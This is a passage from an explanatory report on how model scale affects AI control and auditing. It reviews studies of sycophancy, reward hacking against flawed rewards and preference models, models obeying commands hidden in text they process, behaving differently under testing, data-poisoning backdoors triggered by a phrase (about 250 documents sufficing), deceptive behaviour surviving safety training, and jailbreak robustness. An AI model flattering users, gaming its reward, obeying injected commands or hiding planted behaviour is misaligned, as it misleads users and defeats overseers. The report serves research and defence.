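| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Both columns describe the same models, but the middle one looks like a sudden ability and the right-hand one like steady progress. Small test sets add to the illusion, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed cases of sudden ability in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When they rescored one family of models with a measure that gives partial credit, the jumps disappeared.

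Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. His paper makes a narrower claim, that some of the reported cases are not real. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not fully dispel the notion of emergence. *Frontier AI Regulation* replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. It adds that nobody knows beforehand which partial-credit measure will predict the outcome that matters. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, gives an example of how such a measure can mislead. A model that answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000.

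Later studies have produced mixed results. Du and colleagues, who had found that some exam scores rise only below a certain loss, saw the same threshold with two measures that give partial credit. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes a study by Sun and Wang that covered thousands of models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. However, those models came from many developers, and averaging across them could hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families. The survey also describes work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much models learned, even when they measured the loss.

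The most useful result for auditors in Berti and colleagues' survey comes from Zhao and colleagues. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition tasks, varying the random seed, which sets the initial parameters, among other things. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models split into a group that learned the task and a group that failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but with only one run per size, the improvement could look sudden or gradual by luck. If this holds for large models, auditors who find no problems in one training run can infer little about the next, even if it uses the same data and compute. Testing this at the frontier would take hundreds of training runs, which nobody could afford.

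Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, consider performance curves the wrong evidence for emergence. They count an ability as emergent only if the network has reorganised internally so that a simpler, higher-level description can predict its behaviour. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked inside models and found discontinuities even with continuous measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

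### Auditing: more behaviour than tests can cover

Even if every ability developed smoothly, testing would leave a gap. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that N randomly chosen tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / N,

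because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. For a service that answers 100 million queries a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. Bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests.

The model's size affects this calculation only indirectly, through the range of things a capable model can do and the number of people who therefore use it. An auditor who wants the same assurance separately for each of 100 kinds of task needs a million tests instead of 10,000. *Frontier AI Regulation* says it is nearly impossible to test everything a general model might be good at. A small model with as many uses and users would pose the same problem.

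The rule is also optimistic because it assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the auditor recognises every failure. Attackers look for requests that make a model fail, rather than choosing them at random. Machine-learning systems can also behave differently in testing and in deployment, in which case even a large number of tests without a failure does not give the assurance that the formula implies.

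### Auditing: more parts to explain

Auditors can avoid some of these limits if they understand how a model works instead of sampling what it does, but the difficulty of doing so depends directly on the model's size. Under the corrected scaling formula, increasing training compute from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP raises the compute-optimal number of parameters from 96 billion to about a trillion. If an auditor had to explain every part separately, the work would grow about tenfold, and checking every pair of parts for interactions would take about a hundred times as much work as before.

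This is the auditing mechanism most closely tied to compute, but only loosely, because compute doesn't determine the number of parameters. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have more parameters than dense models for a given amount of compute.

The number of parts in a network also doesn't determine how hard it is to explain, because an explanation can be less detailed than the thing it explains. An engineer, for example, can predict the pressure of a gas without following any molecule. If large networks organise themselves in the way that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require for emergence, they could be easier to explain than small ones. Berti and colleagues report one finding that supports this possibility. Researchers identified the same three-stage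 mechanism for abstract reasoning in models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, but found no robust version of it in four GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion. The GPT-2 models were also older, so their training, and not only their size, may explain the difference.

### Auditing: cost and secrecy

To find out why a model behaves as it does, a researcher would ideally retrain it with one thing changed. Few outsiders can do this for the largest models. According to Ganguli and colleagues, a graduate student trained AlexNet, then one of the larger AI models, on a desktop computer for a few thousand dollars around 2012. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in the largest experiments grew more than 300,000-fold, and universities' share of those experiments fell sharply.

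Running a model takes far less compute than training it. A dense model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so 10,000 tests of 1,000 tokens each take 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or one five-millionth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Even 300 million such tests would take only 0.6 per cent of the training compute, and grading the answers might well be the greater obstacle. As training compute rises, outsiders therefore lose the ability to reproduce a model long before they lose the ability to run ordinary tests on it.

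Secrecy prevents ordinary testing more often than cost does. Schaeffer and colleagues could not run their own tests on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because the developers kept the models private, and a bigger computing budget would not have helped. How much computing researchers can afford also depends partly on policy. Ganguli and colleagues propose shared computing infrastructure for academic and government researchers, and note that training a leading model cost much less than the $5 billion spent on building the Large Hadron Collider.

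### Why a more capable model might be easier to control and check

The opposing theory rests on the fact that following instructions is a skill. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only those with around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions, so that size was not a fixed requirement. Still, a model that misunderstands its user is hard to control even if its goals are harmless, and more capable models misunderstand less often.

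Capability can also make a model easier to inspect. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its answers only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. Written reasoning gives a supervisor something to check. Asking models to judge whether their own answers are true beat the usual ways of measuring confidence only at the largest size tested, 52 billion parameters. If a model can reliably flag its doubtful answers, a supervisor knows which ones to check.

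Such reports help only as far as they are accurate. Berti and colleagues describe a study that used a model's internal activity to predict features of its coming answer, such as its length and whether it would be correct. These predictions were consistently better than the model's own estimates, so the network contained information that its statements left out. Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant with 52 billion parameters to say something offensive. It instead gave examples of other AI systems behaving offensively, got some of the facts wrong, and gave misleading answers when asked whether the examples were correct.

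Capable models can also do some of the checking, as the improvement of judges in the debate experiment suggests. This would ease the shortage of skilled supervisors and reduce the work of grading millions of tests. But the checking model also needs to be checked, and each check can fail. If each step in a chain of four supervisors works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only about 81 per cent of the time.

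Better understanding also does not fix a flawed goal. A more capable model is better at working out what its developer meant, but also at finding what the score rewards. Where the two differ, training strengthens the behaviour that scores higher. The opposing theory is therefore more convincing about failures of competence, where the model would do the right thing if it could, than about cases where training rewards the wrong thing.

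## Experiments on how behaviour changes with model size

Researchers have tested many of these ideas on families of models that differ in size, meaning the number of parameters. In Pythia, a family of ten open-weight models, every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 20 times the parameters took 20 times the compute. When a developer follows the Chinchilla paper's advice to increase training text in proportion to parameters, 20 times the parameters takes 400 times the compute. Most experiments from before 2025 used models that are now far behind the frontier, so a newer test of the same behaviour is stronger evidence where one exists.

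### Flattery and stated wishes

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, weakens control because users get the answer they seem to want even when they need a different one. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that sycophancy rose with model size, and that larger models' answers more often expressed a wish for self-preservation. Such answers are weak evidence of how a model would act, since it can reproduce them from the human writing it was trained on.

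Newer tests of sycophancy mostly show the opposite trend. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on questions with no opinion attached, with a user's correct opinion, and with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the incorrect one, but larger models were sycophantic less often. Larger models also tended to become more confident even when they abandoned a correct answer, which would make their remaining failures harder for a user to notice.

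*SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that, among small open-weight models that read images as well as text, larger models tended to be less sycophantic. The correlation between sycophancy and the logarithm of size was −0.96, with a p-value of 0.002, which imply a sample of only six models. *SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt sway a model. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another, so size explained only part of the result.

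Two studies go against this trend. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that total sycophancy rose with size in most of the vision-language models it covered, although the larger models may have been confused by trick questions rather than flattering the user. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 went along with a misleading hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the older GPT-3.5 did so on none. The paper's explanation is that constructing a plausible argument for a wrong answer takes skill. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24 to 32 per cent of the time. The two models are several generations apart, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

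Sycophancy therefore doesn't always rise with model size. Larger models are more likely to have learned the right answer to a factual question, which counteracts the effect of a user's mistaken hint. Matters of opinion have no right answer to counteract the user's view, so sycophancy could fall with size on factual questions and still rise on political ones.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

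The Inverse Scaling Prize was a broader search for harmful effects of size. It was a public contest for tasks on which models get worse as they get better at predicting text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The organisers received 99 entries and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. They kept some models private so that contestants could not tailor tasks to them. Eleven entries won third prizes, and none met the standard for a higher prize. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

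McKenzie and colleagues propose four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. Larger models rely more on text they have memorised, even when the prompt contradicts it. They are better at imitating human errors in their training data. They can be misled by examples in the prompt that are correct but unrepresentative. They can also become good at an easy task that resembles the one they were given, and do that instead. For instance, when asked what a beagle is not a type of, small models guess, while larger ones tend to choose "dog". A model that overlooks the word "not" is a problem for control, because telling it to avoid a side effect could make the side effect more likely.

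Some of these trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same eleven tasks on PaLM models with 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. The largest used about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but on six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. Five of the tasks show the range of results:

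| What the model had to do | Trend in the contest | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a valid deduction is valid | From nearly 100% right to nearly 0% in most families | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Answer a question containing "not" | From chance to below chance in many families | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Use a new meaning given to a familiar symbol | From above chance to chance or below in over half the families | Fell |
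| Ignore a command inside text it was only meant to process | Improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, then worsened | Worsened |
| Solve a sum after a misleading final example | Worsened | Improved |

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it. They think medium-sized models do the easier task, while the largest can tell the two apart. On four tasks, PaLM's accuracy had kept falling as the model grew. When the researchers added a single worked example to the prompt, accuracy on these tasks either fell and then rose with size or stayed flat. Worked examples with written reasoning raised accuracy on the deduction task to nearly 100 per cent at every model size.

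Performance often recovered only partly, and on several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also obtained mixed results for GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on the deduction task but did worse than chance when asked to end a well-known saying with an unfamiliar word. The contest cannot show how common such failures are, because it rewarded people for finding them.

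The result on embedded commands is the most important for control. Small models couldn't do the basic task at all. Larger models followed instructions better and could do the task, but they also began to obey commands in the text that the user had told them to ignore. Some of the worst performers at large sizes were models fine-tuned on human preferences.

### Flawed rewards

A model can also fail by doing exactly what its training rewarded, if the reward was wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained networks on each flawed reward, varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation, and scored the networks on the intended goal.

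In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the flawed reward but did worse on the intended goal. In four of those, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic case, the networks were meant to shorten journeys but were rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge from a slip road, which slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Larger networks stopped the merging cars altogether. Most cars were already on the main road, so average speed rose, but the cars stuck on the slip road made the average journey longer.

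This is an example of the loophole problem. The flawed and intended rewards were positively correlated in most of the simulations, so a developer who checked that the two usually agreed would have missed the danger. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad networks automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Every detector had at least one case where it was less than 60 per cent likely to rank a bad network as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

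However, two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of goal. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because early restrictions are politically damaging, which the flawed reward didn't include. In the insulin simulation, the larger network reduced patients' health risk further, but its treatment cost more than some patients might want to pay. Both networks did well on the reward they were given, so the results support the narrower claim that stronger optimisation makes omissions from a reward more harmful. The traffic cases are clearer failures. None of the networks was a language model, and some were tiny, so the sizes at which their behaviour changed don't indicate where a language model's might change.

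### Systematic and inconsistent errors

A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal calls for different precautions from one that fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the balance between these failures changes with size. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

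Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors come entirely from inconsistency scores 1.

Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model improves. For example, if a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.30 is squared bias and 0.10 is variance, its incoherence is 25 per cent. A larger model might have an error of 0.12, split equally between the two. Its incoherence would be 50 per cent, even though its squared bias and variance are both lower than the small model's.

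Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters on general knowledge questions. They measured each question's difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about it. Larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistency (variance).

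These results are evidence against the idea that larger models necessarily come to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce, because averaging several answers cancels some of the variation. With OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging doesn't help when a model takes actions in the world that it can't undo.

The length of a model's reasoning predicted incoherence better than the model's size did. When the same model answered the same question several times, the longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones. Part of the control problem therefore depends on how a model is used, which training compute does not measure.

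Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe the training goals for these tasks had no serious flaws. Where a goal is badly specified, they expect the resulting bias to become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources shrink. Their findings therefore do not weaken the traffic experiment's warning. If anything, they imply that an accurate goal matters more as models grow.

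### Alignment training at different sizes

Developers usually try to give a model the right goal through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. An early worry was that this training would make models less capable, a loss called the alignment tax. If the tax grew with model size, developers of the largest models would have the strongest reason to avoid alignment training.

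In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained assistants to be helpful and harmless at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field. After this training, the small models did much worse on tests of knowledge, comprehension and common sense, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on almost all of them. Bai and colleagues call this improvement an alignment bonus. The training also made large models more truthful on a test built around common misconceptions, and the gain increased with size.

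An earlier study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), found a similar pattern without any retraining. Prompting models for helpful, honest and harmless answers made small models significantly worse at a set of tests but made those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better. The extra text may have confused the small models.

The bonus isn't universal. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that training substantially lowered scores on standard tests, and that the loss grew as the models earned more reward. The bonus also measures only ability after training, and a model can keep all its skills and still do things its developer didn't intend. The bonus does weaken the economic argument that developers of large models must choose between a capable model and an aligned one.

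In another experiment, more directly relevant to control, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained the assistant on scores from one model and used the other as an independent check. The two models' scores largely agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training score rose above the independent one, a sign that the assistant was exploiting flaws in the preference model it was trained on. Larger preference models were more resistant to this. Scale can therefore strengthen the preference model as well as the assistant, so a comparison that enlarges only the assistant will exaggerate the danger.

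### Supervisors weaker than the model

Larger judges don't solve the problem if the people who supply the original preferences can't tell good answers from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using weak models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned a ten-million-fold range of pre-training compute.

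If the larger model merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the supervisor. If the labels brought out everything it knew, it would do as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues measured where it fell between these limits:

share of gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the supervisor's accuracy, S the larger model's accuracy after training on the supervisor's labels, and C its accuracy after training on correct ones. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the larger model could reach 90 per cent, a score of 75 per cent means that it recovered half the gap.

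The larger models beat their supervisors in almost every test, but the margins varied widely. On 22 sets of language questions, they recovered more than 20 per cent of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than half at the largest sizes. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the difference in size between the two models grew, and was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the larger models usually recovered only about 10 per cent. This result is the most discouraging, because the task is the closest of the three to what developers do in alignment training.

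Burns and colleagues improved the language results by also rewarding the larger model for confidence in its own predictions, even when it disagreed with its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. A chain of intermediate models, each training the next, improved the chess results, but neither method worked in every setting.

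Larger students were also less likely to copy their supervisors' mistakes, even though the training rewarded copying. This would help with control if it also held for human supervisors, but it may not, for two reasons. First, large models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, which may make human errors much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. Second, that writing includes many human-quality answers to questions like the ones in the tests, so the students already had the relevant knowledge, whereas a model that surpasses people would have no such examples for its most advanced work.

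Later theory supports the more cautious reading. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the method and traces them mainly to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective, so a more capable student still needs a competent supervisor. It also warns against training the strong model for too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already found that when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the data once, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors.

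### Tampering with training data

The labels in that experiment were wrong by accident, but people can also plant harmful examples on purpose, which is called data poisoning. This matters for misuse because someone can use it to remove a model's safeguards, and for control because a developer may unknowingly train on poisoned data.

The early evidence on size was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) covers models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. It reports that the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the planted errors as the smallest model, but that the 11-billion-parameter model was the least affected in a second experiment.

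*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger comparison, of 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2 per cent were harmful. One set of harmful examples taught models to comply with dangerous requests, another taught political bias, and a third taught them to write insecure code under certain conditions. The researchers then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each model's behaviour had changed.

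On average, larger models learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data. For dangerous requests, a tenfold increase in size had an estimated effect of about 0.15 on that scale, assuming the analysis used the natural logarithm. The trend was statistically significant for dangerous requests and political bias but not for insecure code (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 series, however, larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, or that distillation may have affected the trend. They also point to earlier work in which researchers deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into models. Some of that behaviour survived safety training most often in the largest models tested.

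Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied poisoning during pre-training, when larger models are usually trained on more text. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, larger models would be harder to poison because the attacker would have to plant more of it. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. An attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise.

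At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the necessary share had stayed constant, an attack that took 250 documents at 600 million parameters would have taken about 5,400 at 13 billion. The researchers tried only three quantities, so the true minimum could still differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5.

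Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data and found larger models more vulnerable to poisoning. Souly and colleagues found no difference, but they gave larger models far more clean text, which diluted the poisoned documents. The two results may be compatible, because larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. Both indicate that a model's size doesn't protect it. The attacker's task may even get easier, because a larger collection of text offers more places to hide the same number of poisoned documents.

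The gibberish test was chosen partly because it is easy to measure during pre-training, so it is a limited guide to serious harm. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In a third test, they planted a switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. A developer's later training might therefore remove some planted behaviour, though how much probably depends on what was planted and how.

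### Resistance to harmful requests

Most people who want to misuse a model cannot change its training data and must rely on prompts. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether size helps a model withstand prompts designed to make it fail. It used Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tests were simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam. Even small models did well on these before an attack, which made it possible to distinguish a lack of resistance from a lack of ability.

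Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. In tests on film reviews, attacks fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. In tests on spam, however, one Pythia model was easier to fool than another that was less than a fiftieth of its size. Size made no clear difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of words.

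Models that had already had safety training showed a steadier trend. Before any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 assistant refused about 56 per cent of harmful requests and the largest 98 per cent. The researchers then tested attacks only on the requests that each model had initially refused, and resistance improved with each increase in model size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from each example of safety training. When they trained classifiers on examples of attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of resistance. Larger models were also better at resisting slightly altered attacks, but no size reliably resisted heavily altered ones.

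When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained at every model size tested. This advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. The forecast rests mainly on experiments with classifiers and one form of defence, so it is only a hypothesis about today's chatbots.

Larger models learn more readily from examples, which probably explains both the poisoning results and these ones. This makes it easier for a developer to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but also for anyone who can retrain the model to make it comply. Size should therefore reduce misuse more when people can only prompt a model. With an open-weight model, a little fine-tuning may remove even a large initial advantage in refusing harmful requests, while the model keeps its greater ability.

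### How far the results carry

A difference in behaviour between models in a family is good evidence of an effect of scale only if little else varies, and few commercial families meet that condition. Developers often distil small models from larger ones, so a small model can inherit behaviour from a large one. Howe and colleagues suspect this is one reason size made less difference in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. Parameters and compute also usually vary together within a family, so comparisons can't always show which of the two matters.

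Post-training can affect behaviour more than model size does. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured resistance to sycophancy in five Qwen models from three generations. Within a generation, resistance rose with size, in one case from 13.7 at 7 billion parameters to 19.3 at 14 billion. But of two models with 4 billion parameters, the one from the older generation scored 13.1 and the one from the newer generation scored 6.4. This difference is larger than the gain from doubling the size, although the generations may also differ in their pre-training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that training on human feedback improved models' helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size did. A trend measured under one training recipe can therefore fail to predict the behaviour of a model trained under another, even at the same size.

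Extrapolating to larger models is also risky. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions, since alignment training reduced their small models' performance but improved that of their large ones. In the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, a fivefold increase in compute reversed several trends. The largest model in the pre-training experiment on poisoning used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the EU threshold. The largest PaLM model used a quarter of that threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about 370 times as much compute as that PaLM model.

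## Experiments on how well large models can be inspected and tested

An auditor can look inside a model, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or set it tasks and watch what it does. Each of these might be harder with larger models. A larger network has more parts to explain, and a more capable model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning and may be better at telling a test from real use. Auditing is difficult at any size, so the most useful experiments compare small models with large ones, and there aren't many of them.

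### Circuits in a large model

In circuit analysis, researchers try to find which parts of a network produce a particular behaviour, and how. Early work used small models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used the same tools to study how Chinchilla, a model about 600 times larger, answers multiple-choice questions. A model has to work out which answer is correct and then give its letter, and smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do the second step. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 32 per cent when judged on the text of the answers, but only 26 per cent when it had to choose a letter, barely better than guessing. The 70-billion version scored 65 and 68 per cent. Researchers therefore had to use the large model to study this skill.

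The main tool was activation patching. Researchers run the model on one question and replace one component's output with the output it gave on another question, whose correct answer has a different letter. If the model shifts towards the second question's letter, that component helps determine the answer. Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one block of neurons, which makes 5,200 components of the kinds examined. Replacing the outputs of 45 of them recovered most of the model's performance.

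The tools worked on the large model, but working out what the 45 components were doing was harder. Some attention heads seemed to look for "the Nth item in a list" and copy its letter. If that were all they did, they should have worked the same way when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. In that test, a simplified description of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the improvement in the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effect on the answer had a much smaller total effect. They describe the work as very labour-intensive, and it covered only the last stages of one narrow skill. The smaller models could not do the task, so there was no simpler version of the circuit to compare, and these complications may have nothing to do with size.

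### The cost of naming a model's features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a tone of voice. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used this form:

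z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Vz + b

Here x is the signal at one layer, a list of numbers. W gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and V turns the remaining scores back into a signal, x̂. Training adjusts W, V and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

Researchers trained autoencoders on models of increasing size, up to GPT-4, that shared GPT-4's design and training method. With 32 features active per token, autoencoders for larger models needed more features in total to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding features reduced the error by less than it did for smaller models. Because the models differed in little but scale, this is the most direct experimental evidence that size makes a model harder to inspect.

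They also fitted a formula to the error on GPT-4. With k at 32 it reduces to

error ≈ 1.49 / n^0.163 + 0.20,

where n is the number of features and an error of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the average signal. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features, for which the formula gives an error of about 0.30. No number of features removes the last 0.20, though part of that may be noise that means nothing. Halving the other 0.10 would take about 70 times as many features. Larger autoencoders also need more training data, in proportion to n^0.65, so if the cost is proportional to features times data, the compute would rise about 1,100-fold. Allowing more features to be active at once lowers the floor only slightly, to 0.17 at k = 256, and leaves a person with eight times as many features to read at every token.

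Gao and colleagues tested how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder captured by replacing the signal at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pre-training compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with wiping out the signal altogether. The compute comparison is more useful for an auditor because a small difference in loss can hide many skills, and GPT-4's most advanced skills could depend on the part of the signal that the autoencoder misses.

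Autoencoders with more features generally did better on the team's other measures of quality, including whether they contained features the researchers expected to find. But many features, especially in GPT-4, still responded to a mixture of things, and a plausible label can be wrong. One feature in earlier work responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" received a high score because the scoring method barely penalised labels that were too broad. This problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, because their features become more specific.

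### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Anthropic's circuit tracing combines the two approaches. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a "transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features replace a model's neurons, to create a stand-in for the model that is easier to read. Researchers then graph which features influenced which others in producing an answer. For a small 18-layer model, the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original half the time on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. Stand-ins with more features matched the original more often.

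In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This kind of intervention is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because the graph describes the stand-in, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original.

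The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic's researchers tried, and even the successes revealed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding one graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, 10,000 prompts would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. The first version of the method also left out how attention heads select which earlier words to draw on. A later article in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, added this. The researchers did not measure whether they could explain a smaller share of prompts in larger models.

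Research in 2026 has raised doubts about the features themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", in which case they improve on raw neurons less than researchers had hoped. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites a paper titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so if its features look as interpretable as a trained model's, a good score does not show that anyone has understood the trained model. Another 2026 paper reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so two auditors could list different features for the same model. These problems affect the tools at any size, so spending more on larger autoencoders may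 not be enough to keep up with larger models.

### Reading the model's reasoning

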